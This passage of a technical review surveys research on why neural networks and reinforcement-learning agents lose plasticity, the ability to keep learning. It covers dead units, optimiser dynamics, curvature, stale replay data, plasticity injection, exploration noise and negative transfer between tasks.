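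On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, accuracy at every step size the team tested had dropped to at most slightly above that of a linear model. A linear model has no hidden layers, so the networks were gaining almost no accuracy from theirs. The team reset the output layer at the start of every task, which suggests that the damage was in the earlier layers.

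For a second test, they trained an 18-layer network on five classes of small images and added five more at a time until there were 100. The old classes stayed in the training data, so forgetting could not explain any decline. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk forwards using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns only from the agent's current experience. They changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. In a separate experiment, they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then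 collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode.

The constant-friction result matters because neither the reward nor the environment changed. PPO has no replay buffer, so old stored experience did not cause the result either. But an agent that walks badly also collects bad data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that performance in reinforcement learning depends on both the ability to learn and the ability to gather useful experience, and they consider their supervised experiments more definitive.

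They also ran a test that required less computation, using images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new way for each task. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily for the rest of an 800-task sequence. The decline was worst in small networks, but it also occurred in networks with 10,000 units per layer. Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that widening a network reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines the effect of size in language models.

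Dohare and colleagues describe the loss as gradual and irreversible under standard training, but say it may not appear over a small number of tasks. The number of tasks before it appeared varied widely in their experiments. The 18-layer network fell behind a fresh one after eight sets of classes, while the simulated ant's performance began to decline after the first change in friction and collapsed even when friction stayed constant.

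### Inactive units

Klein and colleagues separate the drivers of plasticity loss, such as changing targets and high replay ratios, from the pathologies that develop inside the network. The best-known pathology involves rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every observation, no error signal can pass back through the unit, so the weights leading into it stop changing. Researchers call such a unit dead, and it can recover only if changes in earlier layers make its input positive again.

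In Dohare and colleagues' test with shuffled digits, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With the Adam optimiser the figure reached about 60%, and the loss of plasticity was much worse. Methods that kept units from dying also reduced the loss of plasticity.

Dead units cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. In experiments by Lyle and colleagues (2024), networks with "leaky" units, which keep a small slope below zero and so never go silent, also lost plasticity. A ReLU can also fail in the opposite way, when its input is positive for every observation and it passes that input on unchanged. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie" units. They still learn, but a network full of them behaves like a linear model and can represent only simple functions.

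Juliani and Ash found that agents with more dead units tended to earn less reward. But in a statistical model that also included four other measures, the number of dead units no longer predicted performance on the training mazes, while the size of the weights did. Dead units may therefore be partly a symptom of large weights. Networks can also keep learning with many inactive units, as in the HalfCheetah runs of Bu and colleagues.

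### Adam after an abrupt change

Adam's two running averages, of recent gradients (m) and of their squares (v), become misleading when the targets suddenly change. Adam changes each weight by

u = α × m / (√v + ε)

where α is the step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With steady gradients, m and √v are about equal and the update is about α. By default, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%, so m adapts much faster.

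Suppose a network has nearly finished a task and a weight's gradient has settled at 0.001. The targets then change and the gradient jumps to 1. After one step, m is about 0.1 and √v is about 0.032, so the update is about 3.2 times its normal size. It peaks at about 6.6 times normal after 12 steps, and is still about 3.2 times normal after 100 steps and 1.3 times after 1,000. For the first hundred steps, when the network's predictions are at their worst, the optimiser moves the weight more than three times as far per step as it should.

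Lyle and colleagues showed this effect in 2023 with a network that memorised random labels for images of digits. When they changed the labels, Adam with its default settings diverged and most of the ReLUs went dead. The network then failed at a task that a newly initialised network could solve perfectly. Raising ε and making v adapt faster prevented the failure. In the calculation above, if v also kept only 90% of its old value at each step, the update would never exceed α.

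This mechanism explains some sudden collapses but not every loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant performed much better with retuned Adam, but its performance still declined as the friction changed repeatedly. Their ImageNet networks lost plasticity when trained by plain gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't use Adam's running average of squared gradients, v.

If abrupt changes in the targets cause the problem, gradual changes should do less harm. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random image labels and replaced some of the labels at regular intervals. They varied the share replaced each time but kept the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time barely affected learning, while replacing 10% at a time made it decline rapidly.

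Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, extended this to four benchmarks by blending each task into the next. Depending on the task, they mixed the old and new labels, averaged the old and new images, or drew a growing share of the examples from the new task. In each case, plasticity lasted longer than with abrupt changes. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so the network stays close enough to follow them. They prove this assuming the loss is bowl-shaped around the current solution, and suggest that existing benchmarks may overstate the problem compared with realistic conditions.

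Networks can lose plasticity even when the underlying task does not change. Dohare and colleagues ran a regression task in which they flipped one input bit at a time and kept the function to be learned fixed. Errors still rose over 3 million examples, and with ReLUs they reached the level of a linear model. The learner had just five hidden units, too few to represent the function exactly, so it had to keep readjusting. In another of their experiments, a simulated ant's performance also collapsed without any change in friction.

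### Sharp curvature and large weights

Training can also change the curvature of the loss around the current weights. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in one direction. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by (1 − ηλ) at every step. If ηλ is greater than 2, the error grows, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all the others.

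For example, if the largest curvature is 100, the learning rate η must stay below 0.02. In a direction where the curvature is only 0.1, each step then removes at most 0.2% of the remaining error, and removing 90% of the error takes about 1,150 steps. If the largest curvature rises to 1,000, the network can still learn the new target, but the same correction takes about 11,500 steps.

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested whether training itself sharpens the loss. They started two copies of a network from the same random weights, then trained one on changing targets and moved the other the same distance at each step in random directions. The loss's largest curvature grew in both copies, but much faster in the trained one. In the trained copy, but not the other, the gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, so that a step that reduced the error on one input raised it on another.

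Copies of the network kept improving on the probe task, but the loss fell more slowly for copies made later in training. A network stuck in a poor solution would have stopped improving early, at a high loss. In these experiments, loss of plasticity meant slower learning rather than a fixed limit on what the network could learn.

Large weights may contribute to sharp curvature and can slow learning in other ways too. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), Dohare and co-workers suggested in 2021 that Adam has trouble changing large weights because the step size limits its updates. With updates of 0.001, a weight of 0.01 can double in 10 steps, but a weight of 1 needs 1,000. Very small weights can also slow learning. If the weights into and out of a unit are both near zero, each makes the other's gradient tiny, and both can stay almost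 unchanged.

The evidence linking large weights to loss of plasticity is fairly strong. Dohare and colleagues found that the average weight grew steadily as plasticity declined, and that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the decline. In Juliani and Ash's grid world, weight size was one of the best predictors of how well agents did in later rounds. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained several kinds of network on changing random labels for 15 million steps, and larger weights accompanied loss of plasticity in all of them.

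But small weights alone do not fully preserve plasticity. With L2 regularisation in the shuffled-digits test, units kept dying and the network still lost some plasticity. In the ant task with constant friction, the L2 penalty kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to a good way of walking.

### Similar features and large targets

The last hidden layer gives the output layer a set of features, and the output layer can only combine what it gets. If the features for different observations become too alike, the network cannot change its prediction for one observation without changing the others. Researchers measure the variety of the features by their effective rank:

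effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to the i-th singular value of the feature matrix (a measure of how much the features vary in one direction). If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the network has hardly more than one useful feature.

Dohare and colleagues saw the effective rank fall as plasticity declined, but their comparison of remedies is evidence against low rank as the main cause. Networks trained with L2 regularisation or shrink-and-perturb had a lower effective rank than networks with standard training, yet kept more of their plasticity. Dropout left the rank, the size of the weights and the number of dead units about the same as in standard training but made the loss of plasticity worse.

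Features can also lose variety because the targets are large. In the image-naming task, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that always answers correctly should estimate the right action's value at 100 and a wrong action's at 99. Only the difference of 1 matters for choosing an action, and it is small compared with the 99 that all the estimates share.

To test whether offsets in the targets harm later learning, Lyle and colleagues in 2024 trained networks on random targets plus a constant, then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks did on the new targets, even when those kept the same constant. The targets did not change during the first stage of training, so a large offset alone was enough to cause the harm. They found that the network represents the offset along a single direction in its features, which becomes much larger than the others. The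 problem seemed to disappear in an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 when they changed its output to choose among value ranges instead of predicting one number.

An agent's value estimates usually grow as it improves, so even successful learning produces targets with large offsets. Runaway estimates would produce much larger offsets, in the thousands if the critic's estimates reach the thousands, so divergence could plausibly cause a loss of plasticity as well as wrong values. Klein and colleagues sketch a similar chain, in which large and changing targets cause unstable gradients, these enlarge the weights, and large weights sharpen the loss.

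### No single cause

Many of these conditions appear together, so a correlation between one of them and loss of plasticity is weak evidence that it is the cause. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues reasoned that a real cause should be related to plasticity in the same way in every setting. They trained 128 agents, varying the task, type of image, optimiser and random seed, and examined the size and rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. For each property, they found one setting where it was positively correlated with plasticity and another where the correlation was negative. Larger weights, for example, were associated with more loss of plasticity on colour photographs but slightly less on handwritten digits.

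This rules out each property as the only explanation, but not as one cause among several. The same researchers later described how a real cause could fail the test. Growing weights can damage a network, but once all its units are dead, no gradients pass through it and its weights stop growing. The most damaged networks may therefore have moderate weights.

Researchers concluded in 2024 that several independent mechanisms cause loss of plasticity, so fixing one does not stop the others. Combining weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, with layer normalisation, which controls the inputs to each unit, protected their networks much better than any single measure. They also measured how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another. This influence was mostly weak in a fresh network, but in networks that had lost plasticity in different ways, steps on many different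 inputs changed the predictions in the same few ways.

### Spectral collapse

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose one account of why such different conditions have similar effects. They analyse a simplified network whose response to small weight changes stays fixed during a task. The errors it has to correct then split into separate components. After K steps of gradient descent, component i has shrunk by the factor

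(1 − ηλᵢ)ᴷ

where η is the step size and λᵢ is an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the network can respond in that direction.

The number of training steps determines which components of the error the network can correct. With a step size of 0.01 and 2,000 steps, a component needs an eigenvalue of at least about 0.35 to shrink to a thousandth of its original size. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 82% of its original size after 2,000 steps, but would practically vanish after 200,000. In spectral collapse, most eigenvalues fall so low that the network can correct only a few components in the time available. Dead units, similar features and large weights could all contribute to the collapse.

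On ImageNet pairs, the Hessian still had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated ones remained away from zero. Networks with more usable directions at the start of a task reached higher accuracy by the end of it. Prakash and colleagues also prove that for an infinitely wide version of their simplified network, shuffling the pixels doesn't change how easily a fresh network can learn. They infer that training on earlier tasks, rather than the new tasks themselves, causes the collapse in the shuffled-digits test.

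Interventions gave less consistent results. A penalty on large weights plus a bonus for high effective feature rank preserved plasticity in all four of their tests, including the ant with changing friction. The bonus alone failed in all four, so keeping the features varied was not enough. The weight penalty alone failed on the ImageNet pairs, although Dohare and colleagues had found that it kept networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks of the same kind. The two teams may have used different settings, but the conflict makes it hard to treat any one test of a remedy as proof of a cause.

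### Predicting which networks will learn

An explanation of plasticity loss is more convincing if it can predict which networks will learn a new task well. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) first prove that a network can have varied features and still learn nothing. They construct a small network whose features for n inputs have an effective rank of n − 2. Two of the inputs have identical features, but the new task requires an output of 1 for one and −1 for the other. The output weights start at zero, so no error signal reaches the hidden layer, and the errors on the two inputs cancel in the output layer. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and the network never improves at any step size. A sufficiently wide random network would very probably solve most of the task in one step.

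The example is artificial, as the researchers say, but it shows the limits of rank. A network could tell hundreds of situations apart and still be unable to learn that two particular keys now have different values. A network's ability to learn depends on the new targets as well as on its own state.

They propose a measure called optimisation readiness, which uses the gradient on the new task itself:

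readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖²)

Here g is the gradient over all the data, L is the current loss, and ĝ is the noisy gradient from a small batch. The first factor is large when the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second is close to 1 when different small batches give similar gradients. Wang and colleagues then saved networks at many points during training and tested how often each measure correctly predicted which of two saved networks would reduce its loss by a larger proportion in the next 100 steps, where guessing would be right half the time.

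| Measure | Regression with slowly changing inputs | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 87% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

On shuffled digits, the share of active units was a worse predictor than guessing, and the rank of the Hessian was only moderately useful. The Hessian result weakens the case for curvature as a complete explanation, but it isn't a direct test of spectral collapse because Wang and colleagues measured the rank differently from Prakash and colleagues.

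The networks' ability to learn rose quickly over the first tasks, perhaps because those tasks taught them something useful for similar later ones. It then declined with further training.

Readiness is more useful for predicting how well a network will learn a new task than for explaining why. It is computed from the gradients used for learning, so it measures whether they are weak or noisy but doesn't identify the cause. It also requires examples from the new task, and Wang and colleagues have tested it only in supervised learning, on networks with 5 or 100 units per hidden layer.

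## When the reward changes: rigid network, missing experience or stale data

Suppose the agent in the key maze has trained for a long time and its estimate for the key has settled at 0.81. Someone then empties the room behind the door, and a million steps later the estimate is still close to 0.81. This could happen even if the network still learns as well as a new one, so loss of plasticity is not necessarily the cause.

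The network may be rigid. In that case the agent has opened the door many times since the change, and its buffer is full of trips that ended in an empty room. Training on those trips barely changes the estimate, because dead units, large weights or some other damage keeps the network from fitting the new target.

The agent may instead lack the experience that would correct the key's value. Suppose it had already found a better errand, worth 1, before the room was emptied. It no longer opens the door, so it has never seen the empty room, and the network has had no reason to lower the key's value. The outdated estimate does no harm until the better errand stops giving reward, and then the agent goes back to the key. Missing experience can't explain a high value in an agent that still opens the door on every trip.

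Stale data can have the same effect. The agent has seen the empty room, but its replay buffer still holds older trips on which the door led to a reward of 1. Suppose the buffer holds the most recent 1,000,000 steps and the agent opens the door equally often before and after the change. After 250,000 new steps, a quarter of the stored openings show no reward, so a network that fits the buffer perfectly will value the door at 0.75 and the key at about 0.61. The door's value takes 900,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its old level, or 90,000 with a buffer of 100,000 steps.

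Stale data can also be mistaken for a rigid network. When three quarters of the stored openings have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the lowest average squared error any network can reach on them is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. So a persistently high training error doesn't show that the network has trouble learning.

Researchers can tell a rigid network, missing experience and stale data apart by checking what the buffer contains and what a fresh network learns from it. The buffer-swap experiment on primacy bias relies on the second check.

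| Why the key's value stays high | Door openings in the buffer | A fresh network trained on the same buffer | What would lower the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid network | Mostly show an empty room | Values the key near 0 | Fresh trainable weights |
| Missing experience | Nearly all predate the change | Values the key at about 0.81 | Sending the agent through the door |
| Stale data | Mix paying and empty rooms | Values the key between 0 and 0.81 | Deleting the old openings |

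A critic with runaway estimates would look like a rigid network in this table, since a fresh network would also do better on its data. The size of the estimates distinguishes the two, because true values can't be in the thousands in a maze whose only reward is 1.

### Old rewards in the buffer

Stale data can mislead even an agent that plans. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment from stored experience and uses the model to choose actions. The task had more than one rewarding target. In the second phase, the reward at one target changed to 1, and the agent gathered new data only in the zone around that target. The agent's model still predicted a reward above 1 there at the end of that phase and the next. The paper attributes the error to old data in the replay buffer.

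DreamerV2 had visited the changed target and still had the wrong reward for it, so every plan it made started from a wrong number.

Emptying the buffer at the moment of the change and refilling it with episodes from a random policy didn't solve the problem. The agent then had no data from outside the changed zone to rehearse, so it forgot the rewards it had learned everywhere else. In the key maze, the equivalent would be an agent that learns the room is empty but forgets where the other errands are.

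*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) offers a narrower fix. When a new sample arrives, the buffer deletes only old samples near it. A new trip to the empty room would push out old trips to the full room and leave data from the rest of the maze alone. With this change, DreamerV2 and two other model-based agents adapted to local changes in reward and kept their models accurate elsewhere. Since the fix was to the data, the result also shows that these networks could already learn the new reward.

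### Plasticity injection

Training a fresh network on an old buffer shows what can be learned from that data. It is harder to test a running agent by replacing some of its weights, because this changes its predictions, so it acts differently and collects different data. If its score then rises, the cause could be better learning or just more varied behaviour.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They freeze the last layers of the agent's network, called the head, and add two identical copies of a new head with random weights. One copy trains and the other stays frozen. From then on, the network's prediction for an input x is

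h(x; θ) + h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₂)

Here θ denotes the old head's frozen weights, θ₁ the new trainable weights and θ₂ the frozen copy of the new weights. At injection, θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, so the last two terms cancel and every prediction stays the same.

Suppose the old head values the key at 0.81 and the new, randomly initialized head outputs 0.30 for it. The prediction is 0.81 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.81, so the agent starts with its old value for the key. To bring that value down to 0, training has to move the new head's output from 0.30 to −0.51. This changes only the new head's weights, and the old head stays the same.

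The number of trainable weights also stays the same, because training updates the new head instead of the old one. If the agent then learns faster than an identical agent without injection, the reason can't be that it has more trainable weights. The total number of weights does grow, so the agent needs more memory and time.

Injection leaves the earlier layers, the encoder, in place and still training. When Nikishin and colleagues replaced the encoder as well, scores were the lowest of all the variants they tried, because the network had to relearn its features. If injection doesn't help, the head was probably not the obstacle, but the encoder could still have been.

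They first illustrated the problem with a sequence of value-learning tasks. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they sampled states and computed each state's value from the returns that followed. They then trained one network to predict these values, moving to the next policy's values every 1,000 training steps. A network that kept its weights took longer and longer to reduce its error, while a network reset for each policy could fit every set of values. These targets resemble a real change in value more closely than the scrambled functions of a probe task. But the reward stayed the same throughout, and the values changed only because the policy did.

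### What injection found in Atari games

The main experiments used Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network designed to overestimate values less, on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Nikishin and colleagues compared agents with and without injection, using three random seeds per game. In most tests they injected once, after 50 million frames. They also tried injecting after 25 million and 100 million frames to find out when the agents lost plasticity.

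In Phoenix, the ordinary agent stopped improving, and injection let it escape the plateau and doubled its final score. Injecting earlier helped sooner, which suggests that the agent had lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the ordinary agent kept improving, but the injected agent improved faster towards the end. The timing of the injection made no difference, so the loss of plasticity may not have mattered until around 100 million frames.

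The agent playing Assault also reached a plateau, but injection did not help at any of the three time points. To find out why, Nikishin and colleagues examined a recording of a stronger player. Up to a score of about 2,800, enemies appear only from above and the player needs only to shoot upwards. After that, enemies also come from the left and right. The agent had learned that shooting sideways was useless, but now needed to do so. The researchers concluded that the obstacle was exploration.

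Assault is close to the key problem in reverse, because the agent learned early that two actions had little value and their value later rose. Injection gave it fresh weights but kept the old low estimates for those actions, so it had no more reason to try them than before. This fits the missing-experience explanation, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from watching the game, not from giving the agent examples of successful sideways shots.

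Robotank was the control case. The agent kept improving, showed no sign of trouble and gained nothing from injection.

Nikishin and colleagues sorted all 57 games by looking at the learning curves. Injection gave a consistent improvement in 12 games, a minor one in 18 and a negligible one in 24. It made results worse in 3, noticeably only in Demon Attack. So in nearly half the games, the agent either had no plasticity problem in its last layers or had a bigger problem elsewhere.

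Other tests support the idea that injection works by restoring plasticity. Its benefit grew with the replay ratio and the learning rate and shrank as the network got larger, as expected from earlier work on plasticity. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages had little effect, so most of the gain came from the new weights. A second and third injection added nothing for a network of standard size but helped smaller ones. Across all the games, injection raised the combined score by 20% compared with alternatives including resets and shrink-and-perturb. Starting with a small network and enlarging it later by injection also saved about 20 hours of computing time compared with using a large network from the start.

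Even so, Nikishin and colleagues call loss of plasticity only their "best interpretation" of the gains, because researchers define plasticity loosely and find it hard to measure. They also warn against using injection when the network's values have diverged. If the frozen head values the key at 5,000, the new head has to learn −5,000 to correct it, and the frozen head's error stays in the network permanently.

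### When exploration and plasticity affect each other

Injection separates exploration from plasticity by holding the agent's behaviour fixed at the start. An October 2026 preprint suggests that the two are harder to separate in some agents. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents that control robots in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent's network outputs an average action, and the agent adds random noise with a spread σ. A large σ makes the agent try varied actions, but σ tends to shrink during training.

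A small σ also makes the network harder to train. The gradient for the average action μ contains the factor (a − μ)/σ², where a is the action the agent took. Since a − μ is usually about as large as σ, this factor is about 1/σ. The curvature grows faster, roughly as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and the sharpest curvature about 100 times larger. A learning rate that was safe before may be 100 times too large.

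Grieco and colleagues proved lower bounds of this form under fairly mild conditions and checked them on a simulated robot arm. Every 500 training rounds, they reset σ to its starting value and tracked the gradients and curvature. The fitted exponents were slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the curvature, close to the theoretical values. Because σ jumped while the rest of the network barely changed, the experiment is good evidence that σ caused the changes in gradients and curvature.

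Grieco and colleagues then returned to Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant with changing friction. Retuning Adam and penalizing large weights prevents the ant's usual collapse, and they found that the penalty also kept σ from shrinking as far. Ordinary PPO without the penalty did about as well when they forced σ to follow the same path. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward then stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

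They also locked the robot arm's first joint after training, so the arm had to reach its targets in a new way. Policies whose σ they first reset to 1 adapted much better than the others. The advantage carried over to a real arm, tested on 50 targets with one trained policy per method.

Grieco and colleagues overgeneralize when they argue that σ alone can fully explain why several remedies for lost plasticity work. They tested only PPO with this kind of noise, and Dohare and colleagues found loss of plasticity in image classifiers, which have no σ. The joint-locking test also can't show why the reset helped, because a larger σ both gives the agent more varied experience and makes the network easier to train.

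Still, the result makes the three causes harder to tell apart. An agent that has become very sure of its route to the key may try too narrow a range of actions to find anything better, and the same narrowness may slow its network's learning. If more exploration then helped, missing experience would look like the cause even if the network had been part of the problem.

### Moving the goal in a gridworld

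Changing only the reward is the most direct test of revaluation, and a table of values is the simplest learner to test. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* tested tabular agents in three small grids, each with two possible goal positions. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes with the goal in one position, then for another 10,000 with it in the other. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into lava. The agents had no neural networks, so loss of plasticity couldn't affect them.

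Two of the agents could choose an action and repeat it for up to seven steps. One used cached values and the other used successor representations, and they learned the original goal at about the same speed. After the goal moved and the agents had to revise what they knew, the one with successor representations was about 3.5 times as fast as the next-best agent in the hardest grid.

The step size was 1, so each update replaced the old estimate completely. Old values can still persist, because the estimates are computed from each other. In a simple example, square A is next to the old goal, square B is one step further back, and the discount factor is 0.99. When the agent moves from A to the old goal and finds nothing, its estimate for that move drops from 1 to 0. But it still values moving from A back to B at about 0.98, because B's value was computed from A's old value. When the agent goes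 to B, its estimate for returning to A falls only to about 0.97. Each move between the two squares lowers the estimates by about 1%, so they take about 230 moves to fall to a tenth.

The agents with cached values also kept returning to the old goal, so they depended on random actions to find the new one. They took a random action 5% of the time, so with four possible actions, the chance of taking a particular one at random was 1.25%. If reaching the new goal needed three particular moves in a row that the agent didn't already favour, an attempt would succeed about once in 512,000 tries. The agent is again missing experience, this time of the alternative, though it has plenty of evidence that the old goal is empty.

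These tests used one length of training before the move, so they don't show whether longer training makes the revision slower.

### Switching between Atari games

A larger change is to replace the whole task. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network, on a repeating sequence of Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. Runs used five or ten games, and the longest lasted 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

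The agent did reasonably well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it usually learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, until in some cases it didn't improve at all. The same pattern appeared with visits of 10 million and 50 million frames, and with an ordinary deep Q-network. Abbas and colleagues compared these results with an agent reset before every visit, but instead of running that agent, they repeated the learning curve from the first visit to each game. Since a reset agent starts afresh every time, the repeated curve is a fair estimate of its average performance, but it doesn't show the variation between real runs.

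Stale data can't account for most of the loss. Rainbow's buffer holds 1 million frames, so the previous game's data is gone after the first 5% of a visit. Missing experience is harder to exclude, because a network that plays badly also gathers poor data. But halfway through each visit, the agent was failing to fit even the data it had. On the tenth visit to Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its training error was large, compared with 75% in an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. In the agent that switched games, gradients had almost vanished and fewer than 1% of the units in parts of the network were active.

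To test whether the inactive units were the cause, Abbas and colleagues replaced each unit with a pair, one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, so that one of the two is active for almost any input. About half the units stayed active, and the agent matched or beat the reset baseline in all five games. On single games without switching, the original and paired units did about equally well, so the paired units were not simply better at Atari.

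The repaired agent still forgot everything it had learned about a game between visits and had to relearn it each time, as the original agent did. In the maze, such an agent would lose its old value for the key while doing something else, so loss of plasticity on its own doesn't lead to entrenched values.

The size of the change also mattered. When Abbas and colleagues switched between modes of a single game, they saw clear loss of plasticity only in Breakout, where some modes let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it maintained its performance in all but one mode. They ran each condition only five times and present the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always do.

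### When one task blocks the next

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained Soft Actor-Critic and PPO agents on three tasks in a row from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The tasks were sweep-into, push-wall and window-close, for 3 million steps each. Both kinds of agent could learn push-wall from scratch, but after sweep-into they failed at it completely. They then learned window-close much better than they had learned push-wall. If loss of plasticity simply built up with training, window-close should have been the hardest to learn because it came last.

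Researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that earlier learning makes a new task harder than it would be for a beginner. A general loss of the ability to learn does not easily explain it, since the same network later learned something else. The usual signs of lost plasticity were also mixed during push-wall. Many units were inactive and the features had lost variety, but the curvature measure and the size of the weight changes suggested no loss of plasticity. Four remedies for lost plasticity, including the paired units that had worked for Rainbow, left success on push-wall well below that of an agent trained from scratch.

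Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments on 39 pairs of tasks, using two algorithms and ten random seeds. The harm depended on which task came first and which came second. With Soft Actor-Critic, tasks from the "Plate" group caused little trouble in either position. Tasks from the "Push" group were harmed when they came second but did little harm to later tasks. Tasks from the "Sweep" group were harmed when they came second and also harmed later tasks. PPO was generally worse affected.

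Ahn and colleagues' remedy also works as a test. One actor and critic learn each new task from new random weights. A separate actor then learns to copy the first actor's behaviour and the stored behaviour from older tasks. The copying preserves old skills without affecting how new ones are learned. Ahn and colleagues measured transfer as the success rate right after learning a task minus the success rate from scratch, and forgetting as the later drop from the best success rate on an old task. The table gives the averages for a sequence of tasks they chose because negative transfer was severe.

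| Method | Transfer, Soft Actor-Critic | Transfer, PPO | Forgetting, Soft Actor-Critic | Forgetting, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training one network | −0.500 | −0.624 | 0.504 | 0.331 |
| Keep training, and imitate old behaviour | −0.513 | −0.608 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Fresh networks, then copy | −0.041 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

Imitating old behaviour almost eliminated forgetting and did nothing for transfer. Only the fresh networks learned new tasks about as well as a beginner.

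Another comparison suggests that the old knowledge itself did some of the harm. In an earlier method, a fresh network learns the new task while also receiving features from a network that holds the old skills. Ahn and colleagues found that an agent using this method still struggled with push-wall, but the same agent without the old features could learn it. Because the network being trained was fresh, its rigidity can't explain the failure.

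These experiments don't show how the old skill interfered with learning the new one. PPO has no replay buffer, so stale data can't explain its failures. Poor exploration might, since an arm that has learned to sweep may rarely try the movements that push-wall requires. Grieco and colleagues' result suggests that σ may also have shrunk during the first task, making PPO's actions less varied and the policy harder to train. Neither explanation easily accounts for the success on window-close, unless that task needs less exploration. Ahn and colleagues did show that learning one task can prevent an agent from learning a particular later one. In the key example, an agent might learn many new things and still fail to learn the one that replaces fetching keys.

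### Varying the length of training

To show that long training makes a learned value harder to change, an experiment has to vary the length of training and then measure how quickly the value or the behaviour falls. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, did this in a simulation of lever-pressing. Their model starts from experiments in which animals first earn rewards by pressing a lever, then get them whether or not they press. The animals come to press less, but this change is slower after long training.

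The model has two recurrent networks (networks that carry information from one step to the next). A control network chooses the actions and learns from reward. A default network learns to imitate it, under a penalty that keeps the default simple. The control network in turn pays a cost for departing from the default. Leaving out the penalty on the default, the control network maximises

expected reward − α × D(π‖π₀)

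where π is its probabilities for each action, π₀ is the default's probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another) and α sets how much departing costs. If each choice stands alone, the best policy multiplies the default probability of each action by exp(reward/α) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose α is 0.1, the model's usual setting, and resting is now worth 0.2 more than pressing because pressing takes effort. After short training, the default might press half the time, and the best policy then presses about 12% of the time. After long training, the default might press 99% of the time, and the best policy still presses about 93% of the time, even though the agent already values resting more. Pressing fades as the default slowly copies this policy. If the default fully matched the policy before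 each update, the pressing rate would fall from 93% to 64% and then to 20%.

In the simulation, as in the animals, pressing declined more slowly after longer rewarded training. The effect was weaker when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the default network. They compare this with rats, in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region linked to habits, partly protects against the inflexibility caused by long training.

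This is a case of early learning that becomes harder to undo with practice, and it meets much of the definition of entrenchment. But the cause is an objective that rewarded the control network for staying close to its habit, not loss of plasticity. The network could learn that pressing was pointless and would still press. In the maze, such an agent might correctly value the key at 0 and keep fetching it. Plasticity injection into its critic wouldn't change that.

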